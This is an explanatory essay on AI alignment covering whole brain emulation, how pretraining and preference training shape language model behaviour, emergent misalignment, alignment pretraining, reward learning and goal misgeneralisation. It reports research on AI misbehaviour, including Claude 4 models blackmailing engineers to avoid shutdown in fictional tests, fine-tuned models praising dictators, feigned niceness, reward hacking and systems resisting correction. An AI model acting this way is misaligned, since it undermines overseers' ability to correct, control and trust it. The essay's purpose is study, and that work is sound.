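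Dalrymple argued that a wiring diagram isn't enough, because the proteins in a neuron's membrane determine how it reacts to a signal, and there are probably dozens of importantly different kinds. The plan was to label each kind with its own colour code and photograph the whole brain by expansion microscopy. Dalrymple worked out the cost roughly like this:

- A brain and spinal cord of 1,400 cm³, swollen elevenfold in each direction, fill about 1.9 m³.
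- A microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ m³ a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
- Finishing in ten years (3 × 10⁸ seconds) therefore takes about 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each cost $120 billion.

Binder's later estimate of $4 billion assumes much faster microscopes. Dalrymple also thought X-ray machines could do the scanning more cheaply, for about $3 billion, if the shape of a synapse turned out to reveal its proteins.

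In the comments, Dalrymple added that uploads made by any known process probably couldn't learn or form memories. They might still be useful if people could break alignment research into short tasks that need no memory, but Dalrymple was unsure whether that was possible. Dalrymple had already stopped pursuing uploading and didn't expect it to save the world even if the copies could learn.

### Learning the copy instead of scanning it

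Wyeth's own plan, which needs no scan, is to train a network from scratch to predict what a person does next, using recordings from that person's brain and what the person sees and hears. At first, the recordings would nearly reveal the action, for example by showing the signal that is about to move a hand. Developers would then supply older and older recordings, so the network would have to model more of the thinking between the recording and the action.

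The recordings are meant to answer an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting a brain's actions can be harder than producing them, because the network has to assign probabilities to all the actions the brain might take, while the brain only has to produce one. A network that predicts well might be smarter than the person and might have its own goals. Brain data makes the prediction easier, so the network has less need to be smarter than the person. Wyeth warns against starting from a large pretrained model for the same reason.

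The 2023 dialogue already considered training a network on neural activity, and both Thiergart and Dalrymple had doubts. Such a network could match the person in familiar situations but differ from them in new ones. A simulation built from a good enough scan would calculate the person's behaviour from the mechanism that produces it, so it would not have to generalise from examples. Wyeth treats generalisation as an ordinary machine learning problem that researchers can solve. Until they do, training on neural activity has the main weakness of supervised learning and loses much of what made copying a brain attractive.

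### Would the copy be trustworthy?

Small chemical changes to the brain can noticeably affect the mind. Antidepressants alter people's emotional reactions, benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing one amino acid in a single protein measurably affects thinking. But people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Binder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent but changed, like someone on long-term medication, though it might also be "effectively drunk or insane".

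For alignment, a flawed brain emulation that still speaks coherently would be worse than one that talks nonsense, because people could miss a subtle change such as a slight loss of honesty. They also couldn't compare the copy with the original person, because the scan would have killed that person.

Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the person copied. *3. Uploading*, an essay on AI and ethics, observes that uploads are not aligned with humanity because people are not aligned with one another. Commenters on Wyeth's post raised the same problem. Wyeth would copy more than ten people, and expects the decent ones to band together and restrain the others, as people do now. But the copies would have no body, and their employer could duplicate them or switch them off. No human has lived in those conditions, so a person's good record is weaker evidence of how their copy would behave.

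The faster an emulation runs, the sooner its values drift. At Binder's upper limit of about five times human speed, an emulation lives through ten years in two. Wyeth answers that people usually approve of how their values have changed. One commenter objected that this is mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by their current values, and their earlier selves might not have agreed.

Competition is another problem, because a company that kept to faithful human copies might lose to one that redesigned minds for speed and memory. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, say that emulation is "not a stable resting point", though it may help people build safe AI. Wyeth hopes that regulation would restrain the less careful company, or that emulated researchers would find safe ways to improve themselves.

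### What an overseer could do

An emulation can be paused, compared with another copy, or restored from an earlier copy. Restoring is especially useful against drift. A retailer who resets an emulated clerk every morning avoids ten years of changes in its values, but the clerk also loses whatever it learned the day before. Dalrymple's uploads probably couldn't have learned at all, so they would have had this protection without being reset.

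A copied brain would be harder to retrain predictably than a trained network. A developer who dislikes how a trained network handles refunds can change the loss or the reward and train again. In principle, someone could also retrain an emulation by adjusting its connection strengths until it approved the right claims. But those connections also hold the clerk's memories and loyalties, and nobody could predict what else would change. The result would no longer be the person the retailer chose to trust. Without retraining, overseers would have to rely on instructions, persuasion and incentives, as they do with employees.

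Binder thinks developers can already see much more of what happens inside language models than they could inside a copied brain, even though an overseer could record every neuron in the copy. Binder also thinks developers will have put far more work into testing language models.

### What copied people would be owed

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes two dangers for AI developers: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. With emulations, precautions against the first can easily lead to the second. Resetting a clerk every morning is a sensible precaution when the clerk is a program, but if the clerk is a person, each reset destroys a day of that person's life.

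Whether an emulation would be conscious depends on questions that neuroscience hasn't answered. A faithful emulation would be conscious if consciousness comes from what neurons compute, but it might not be if consciousness needs living tissue. The case for consciousness is still stronger for an emulation than for a language model. Both might plead not to be deleted, but the emulation's plea would come from a process with the same structure as the one behind a human plea. Mineault says present-day simulated flies are not conscious.

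The clerk could agree to all this before the scan, but the copy has to do the work and might change their mind on the first day. An ordinary employee could then resign. Employers have a safety reason to let the copy do something similar, since Wyeth thinks that a copy made to work constantly without pay might try to escape.

One commenter on Wyeth's post feared that people would keep emulations on private servers and abuse them undetected. Governments protect citizens partly because citizens can rebel, which emulations on someone else's server can't do. But if emulations had the vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election. Wyeth wants the earliest emulations to help write the rules, which makes the choice of whom to copy first even more important.

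### Cost and timing

Binder bases the running cost on a fairly detailed model from the 2025 report. That model updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. On arithmetic alone, this would occupy some 200,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the calculation becomes much cheaper and memory becomes the limit. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and the synapses need about 3.5 petabytes, including room for the data that learning would require:

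3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips

Binder rounds this to 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might bring it down to 10,000, though nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work without them. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These are rough figures, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that derive them.

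At the middle estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulated clerk who took five minutes over a refund request would cost about $3,300 per decision. The price is less absurd for trusted researchers. Running twenty of them all year at five times human speed would cost about $7 billion and produce up to a century's work, compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars already spent on AI.

A stronger objection is that emulation would arrive too late to help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Binder expects AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce an emulation, and more likely over a year, because neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish and researchers would have to test the method on mice. So emulations would matter only if governments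 imposed a lasting halt on other AI development. Binder gives about a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful. Seth Herd, replying on LessWrong, agreed that emulation is unlikely to help and is a bad investment. Wyeth also expects emulations to be much less efficient than ordinary AI and would like a pause, but thinks people would devote more computing power to emulations because they would trust them more.

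*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a failed attempt at emulation could be worse than none. Solving every problem would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would mostly help other developers use the findings about the brain to build more capable AI, including brain-like AGI that copies no particular person. One LessWrong commenter mostly agreed but thought that mapping the brain's wiring would do more good than harm.

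Binder considers the danger small because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. Binder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, assuming that neuroscience's contribution to AI is 3% and comes gradually. Binder also considers the possibility that neuroscience makes a single large discovery of something deep learning lacks. If there were a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, the expected contribution would be about 10%, which Binder thinks is generous.

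## What does a model gain from learning to imitate human text?

A language model is a neural network that learns during pretraining to predict human text. Much of this text records how people reason, apologise, bargain and refuse. The human-data prior that the model gains from it leaves out whatever people thought but never wrote down. Whole brain emulation would copy the brain itself rather than just its writing, but brain scans are far harder to collect than text.

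### From prediction to behaviour

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure checks these against the token that the author actually wrote. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

This is the loss from the refund network, averaged over every position in the text.

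Suppose clerks respond to a certain kind of complaint by offering a refund in 70% of documents and a replacement in 30%. The model's average loss at that point is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives those two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With 0.9 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.76. To produce text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that predicts clerks well will therefore offer refunds about as often as clerks do, although the loss contains nothing about refunds or how to behave.

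The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models learn from people in a strange way. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what queueing leads to, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream. When a model sees in pretraining that people write a word in some context, training directly makes it write that word there too, without any desire. Byrnes attributes about 99% of the competent behaviour of current language models to imitation. People who write kindly seldom become hostile to their readers later, so kindness that a model learns by imitation mostly lasts too.

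Good prediction also requires some grasp of what people want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with pretraining only, continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do that, it had to keep track of both David's ambition and Linda not knowing about it.

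### Instructions, principles and examples

A base model, which has only been pretrained, can already serve as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues describe one method, which is to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation is another helpful reply.

The retailer could give such a system a page of ordinary English telling it to refund people whose goods came late or broken, be careful with repeat claims, and ask an employee if something looks odd. The retailer's database doesn't record honesty, but a language model was trained on text that uses the word in so many contexts that it can apply it to a new message roughly as a clerk would, with some mistakes. The retailer could also add ten old decisions as examples, or explain the purpose of the ten-day limit so that the model can handle a case no rule covers,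 such as a parcel of medicine.

Prompts like these don't change the model's weights, and the model may still imitate some other kind of human writing, such as a rude reply. Developers therefore add post-training, which is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further supervised learning on a smaller set of examples, and preference training, in which people only have to recognise a good reply, not write one.

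### Preference training with a KL penalty

The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. If π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability of reply *x*, π(*x*) is the new model's and *r*(*x*) is the reward, the quantity to maximise is

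*J*(π) = Σ π(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σ π(*x*) ln[π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities differ more. β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible policy looks like. Define

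π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*x*) = β ln[π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)] + β ln *Z*. If we put this into *J*, the π₀ terms cancel:

*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β Σ π(*x*) ln[π(*x*)/π\*(*x*)]

The first term is the same for every π. The remaining sum is a KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So *J* is highest when π = π\*, and the best policy is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(reward/β).

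Suppose a customer writes about a late parcel, and the base model has three possible replies.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Probability after training, β = 1 | Probability after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promise to look into it | 0.60 | 0 | 42% | 21% |
| Clear, correct decision | 0.30 | 1 | 57% | 79% |
| Insult | 0.10 | −2 | 1% | under 0.1% |

For β = 1, the products are 0.60, 0.30 × *e* ≈ 0.815 and 0.10 × *e*⁻² ≈ 0.014. Dividing each by their sum, 1.429, gives the percentages. As β approaches zero, the probability of the clear decision approaches 100%. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, and in practice it makes models repetitive and less fluent.

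The formula makes it very hard for preference training to bring out behaviour that the base model almost never shows. A reply with a base probability of 10⁻¹² needs a reward advantage of β ln(10¹²), or about 27.6β, to rival a reply whose base probability is close to 1. In the table, the largest difference in reward is only 3. In practice the rare reply would probably never even appear during training, so it could not earn any reward. (Any particular long reply is improbable, so the comparison makes sense for kinds of reply, not exact wordings.)

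If two replies earn equal reward, the exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. The same applies to dispositions, if we treat the base model as a mixture of characters. Byrnes applies this to lasting niceness and niceness that ends when betrayal would be advantageous, which raters can't tell apart. Suppose the base model shows lasting niceness 30% of the time, feigned niceness 1% of the time, and something unpleasant or incoherent otherwise. Training that removes everything else leaves about 97% lasting and 3% feigned. The ratio is still 30 to 1, but feigned niceness is about three times as common as before.

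Real training only approximates this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want, partly because people disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Developers also use other kinds of reinforcement learning that optimize models much harder, which raises the risk of reward hacking.

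### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues think of post-training as choosing and refining a character. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the character who answers users. They suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give that answer to that request, since training should make the Assistant more like that person.

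Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors", as a human author would. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded it. Researchers also trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

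*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions formed early in pretraining, and researchers could still use the early versions to steer the model after post-training.

Nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. Views range from the network being a neutral simulator, in which only the characters have goals, to the network having alien goals of its own and wearing the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues are unsure, and one of their experiments suggests that the simplest version of the theory is wrong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a request for help with mass poisoning, and cut the message off just before the result. The model continued with the result that led to the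 dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model was usually near 50%. The missing word was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting,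 and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

Persona selection offers an explanation in which fine-tuning examples act as evidence about the character the model is playing. A programmer who quietly inserts security holes is probably malicious, while one who writes insecure code for a security course probably isn't. If a saboteur is twice as likely as an honest assistant to give each insecure answer, ten such answers multiply the odds of a saboteur by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Gradient descent won't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as an update on evidence is too strong.

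The effect also appears outside code. In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. Every set caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. Using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also caused it. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, which suggests that the bad character was already easy for the model to adopt. Some of the models trained this way referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

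Wang and colleagues also found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that the insecure code had caused.

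Later work complicates this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial requests and replies made from the same content did. This may be because the replies, unlike the documents, are presented as the Assistant's own words and so are evidence about the Assistant.

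Nadaf's own experiments used a 14-billion-weight model. Blocking a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was meant to learn. In a separate test, models trained on the "security course" version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%). So the result that best supports the persona explanation did not replicate in this smaller model.

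The misaligned character is not always coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to maintain any persona. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a seemingly instant recovery from misalignment depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data.

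In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the widest comparison so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the area of training. They divided each change in the rate of bad behaviour by the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% would count as 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen's may be low because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved. A developer therefore can't assume that a small, specialised fine-tune will leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged.

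### Changing what the training text says about AI

If post-training selects from characters in the training text, developers can also add better characters to that text. This is most useful for traits that are rare in human writing, such as being comfortable with being switched off. If extra documents raised the base probability of such a trait from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, the reward advantage the trait needs would fall from 27.6β to 6.9β.

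In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and behaving well in the other's.

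The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. Only some of the questions had matching scenarios in the artificial documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
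|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped much more than filtering did, even on scenarios they hadn't covered. Even after identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

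These were small models answering two-option questions, which is very different from acting in the world. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra bad examples did better after post-training than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training then discouraged. Tice and colleagues also found that their method didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Training on a constitution

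Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The version published in January 2026 moved from a list of rules towards explained principles (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). A hand-coded system couldn't use such a document unless someone first turned every principle into rules.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this approach to fix a failure in which Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that the tests gave them. The team concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved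 worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well only cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth that size, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement. That result is more encouraging because giving a user advice is very different from being tempted to commit blackmail. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

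### Limits of the human prior

A model that learns from human writing learns about lying, sabotage and revenge. That writing includes fiction, in which AI systems often turn on their makers. Developers can make a model less likely to behave in these ways, but removing every description of such behaviour from the training text would also remove much of what the model needs to recognise fraud, for example in a refund request.

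Models don't always generalise as people do, either. They have rated 9.11 as greater than 9.9, and researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think that in such cases the network is still simulating a human-like character, but badly. They may be right, but a retailer would still be harmed if its program approved every claim containing a certain string.

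The most serious limit is that people can measure a model's loss but not the goals it learns in training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that fine-tuned models could acquire goals that extend beyond the situations in training, and could appear aligned when they aren't. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a simple case in which two goals fit the same fine-tuning data. Their models choose ships for trade routes, either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of rules. The team first trained models on documents that favoured one goal, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both goals led to the same choice.

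When the team later tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. This is what we would expect from the KL formula, since examples that fit both motives equally well leave the earlier preference in place. But when the team replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time. Baines and colleagues caution that they tested public methods, and that AI companies may have better ones.

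The two charter models were hard to tell apart in conversation because both could state the rules and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. An inspector would have had to watch them choose ships to find out which one still followed it.

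## What changes when behaviour is learned from reward?

The models that chose ships had learned from human text before anyone gave them a goal. A system trained by reward alone starts with random weights, so any goal it develops must come from the reward and from what it learns about earning it.

A system can learn by strengthening the actions that come before a reward, but this works poorly when the reward arrives much later, because any of many earlier actions might have earned it. More powerful systems therefore also learn to predict reward, and these predictions can lead the system to behave differently than the reward function would.

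### How an actor-critic learner works

An actor-critic learner has two learned parts. The actor, or policy, gives a probability to each possible action. The critic, or value function, estimates how much reward the system will earn from the current situation onwards. Suppose the refund program earns 1 point when a case closes and loses 2 if it reopens. One step of training might go like this:

1. A customer reports a broken lamp. The critic's estimate for this situation, V(*s*), is 0.4 points. The actor picks an action, which is to ask for a photo.
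2. The customer sends one. The case is still open, so the reward *r* is 0, but the critic's estimate for the new situation, V(*s′*), is 0.7.
3. The training procedure calculates how much better things went than the critic predicted: δ = *r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*). The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. If we set it to 1, δ is 0.3.
4. The procedure moves V(*s*) part of the way towards the better figure. If it moves a tenth of the way, V(*s*) becomes 0.43.
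5. It also changes the actor's weights to make asking for a photo more likely in such situations, in proportion to δ. A negative δ would have made it less likely.

Asking for a photo earned no points and became more likely only because the critic's estimate rose. Over thousands of cases, these estimates carry information about reward back from the end of a case to its earliest decisions.

Some systems also learn a model of their environment, so they can predict where a series of actions would lead before taking any of them. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games, works this way. The reward function can score only what has happened, so such a system compares plans largely by the critic's estimates of how good their predicted outcomes are.

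### When the value function and the reward function disagree

The refund program's reward function is two lines of code, which the retailer can read. Its value function is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what it has learned to rate highly. So an inspector who has checked the reward function still hasn't checked the value function, which the program uses to choose between plans.

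Byrnes distinguishes two failures in *Foom & Doom 2*. In specification gaming, the reward function rewards the wrong thing. For instance, a system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored highly by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may reward the right thing, but the system has learned to pursue something else that happened to coincide with reward during training.

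In a simple case from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, it would have earned the same reward whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right.

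The refund program could fail in the same way. Suppose it loses 5 points whenever an audit finds that it paid a fraudster, but every customer who sent a photo during training had received broken goods. The critic learns to predict a good outcome from paying customers who send photos. After release, fraudsters start sending fake photos and the program pays them, though the reward function would penalise each of those payments.

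If the program is still learning, it receives the penalties and the critic's estimates fall. Byrnes therefore thinks that goal misgeneralisation matters less in systems that never stop learning, with two exceptions. The first is actions that nobody can undo, such as a system copying itself to another server, because the penalty comes too late. The second is actions that the system avoids on purpose. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but they expect to dislike what they would become, so they never experience the reward that would change their minds. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward function. That is admirable in a person, but a developer would not want an AI system to protect its current aims from correction in the same way.

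If developers freeze the program's weights at release, as they do with most current models, the program will keep paying the fraudsters until somebody retrains it.

### Go without human games

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human players. Its designers trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a move that, by its own network's estimate, a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times.

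AlphaGo Zero, a year later, trained without human games. Its designers gave it the rules and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It began with random moves. For each position, a search through possible continuations found a better move than the network's first guess, and training adjusted the network towards choosing that move and correctly predicting the winner. After three days it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. The designers also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves better but was much worse at winning.

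In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) add that AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, found new strategies that changed how people play. They concede that systems of this kind didn't make the move from games, which have exact rewards, to open-ended tasks. In Go, a winning move can be inhuman because winning is the only goal. The retailer wants several things that the points leave out, and a program without human data has no other way to learn them.

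### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes points out that skilful behaviour needs an explanation, since random outputs almost never add up to a working plan. For a language model, the explanation is mostly imitation, which brings something like human habits and desires along with the skill. A system that learned from reward acts skilfully because its actions are part of a plan, which past rewards have led it to pursue.

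A system that learns its behaviour from reward can learn a great deal about people without caring about them. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want and believe, and then kill them. A reward learner may treat a customer's distress only as a fact about the environment that helps predict whether the customer will appeal. If kindness earns reward only in the 95% of cases where someone might check, the system has no reason to be kind in the other 5%. Byrnes concludes that if a future system of this type seems nice, it is almost certainly pretending, unless someone has invented a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself.

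The argument gives a good reason not to expect kindness from reward alone, but scheming requires more than a lack of kindness. A program whose only goal is to close its current case has little reason to deceive anyone for a benefit that would come next year. Byrnes accepts this in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), where he attributes the danger to preferences about the distant future, but he doubts that a system without such preferences could compete with one that has them.

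### How much of a model's skill comes from imitation?

Current language models learn from both sources. After pretraining and preference training, developers use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the model's code. Byrnes illustrates how much each stage contributes with invented probabilities that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof. We can measure each improvement in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so one bit means the probability doubled.

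| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After preference training | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or about 95%. On these numbers, reward training works only because pretraining came first, since a proof the model never produces can't be rewarded.

The figures are guesses, and the starting one, 10⁻⁵⁰, is arbitrary. It is the chance that a model choosing at random from 100,000 tokens produces one particular string of ten. Any real proof is much longer, so a realistic starting figure would give pretraining an even larger share of the bits. But many of those bits account for spelling, grammar and notation, which have little to do with motives.

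A few bits can also change a model's character a great deal. In the earlier example of preference training, lasting niceness was 30 times as common as feigned niceness. RLVR's 4.9 bits correspond to a factor of 30, so if RLVR favoured feigned niceness as strongly as it favours correct proofs, the two would become equally common. Byrnes expects a shift in this direction because RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it. In Byrnes's view, developers give up some trustworthiness for each gain in competence. Better tests would reduce this loss, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

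Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models, given enough attempts, could solve at least as many problems as versions trained with RLVR, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Byrnes mentions the result but isn't sure how far to trust it. One commenter replied that AI companies were investing heavily in a wider range of reward tasks and no longer accepted that reward only selects from what pretraining provides. Byrnes agrees that this rule of thumb may fail as RLVR grows, and says people should worry more about scheming if it does.

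### What would go in the reward function?

Byrnes is mainly concerned with brain-like AGI, a future AI that would use the brain's learning methods without copying any particular brain. Byrnes expects it to overtake language models. In Byrnes's theory, the cortex starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply rewards, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry, and every human desire, including the desire for justice, grows out of these rewards. Programmers who built such a system would have a "reward function slot" in their code and could put anything there. Their choice matters because the learning method doesn't supply any aims. For example, if the reward is always zero, the game-playing AI MuZero keeps making random moves.

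Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner could not get its reward from a classifier, a network trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, even though preference training uses one. Preference training starts with a model that already behaves sensibly and changes it only slightly, with a KL penalty to keep the change small. If the model is optimised harder, it finds outputs that the classifier wrongly scores highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over, which is useless but harmless. A brain-like learner starts by moving at random, so it needs strong optimisation to learn anything. By the time it finds the classifier's mistakes, it may also plan well enough to exploit them in harmful ways.

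A classifier also gives the same score to a system that doesn't do bad things and one that does them without getting caught. Byrnes expects a system trained on that score to learn to avoid getting caught.

Commenters on the essay defended classifiers. One argued that judging is easier than doing, that the judge can be as capable as the system it judges, and that spam filters and other learned classifiers work well in practice. Byrnes replied that people improved those classifiers by correcting them after each failure, which doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible. A judge as capable as the system would also need to plan and reason, so developers would have to align the judge first. The reply is convincing for a system that could escape or seize control, but less convincing for one that decides refunds, because people can find and correct most of its mistakes.

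Byrnes would prefer a reward function that people can read, and guesses that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all 500-line programs would make bad reward functions too. Readable code lets people argue about the reward, as they can about the costs in ACAS X, but they would still have to work out what code to write.

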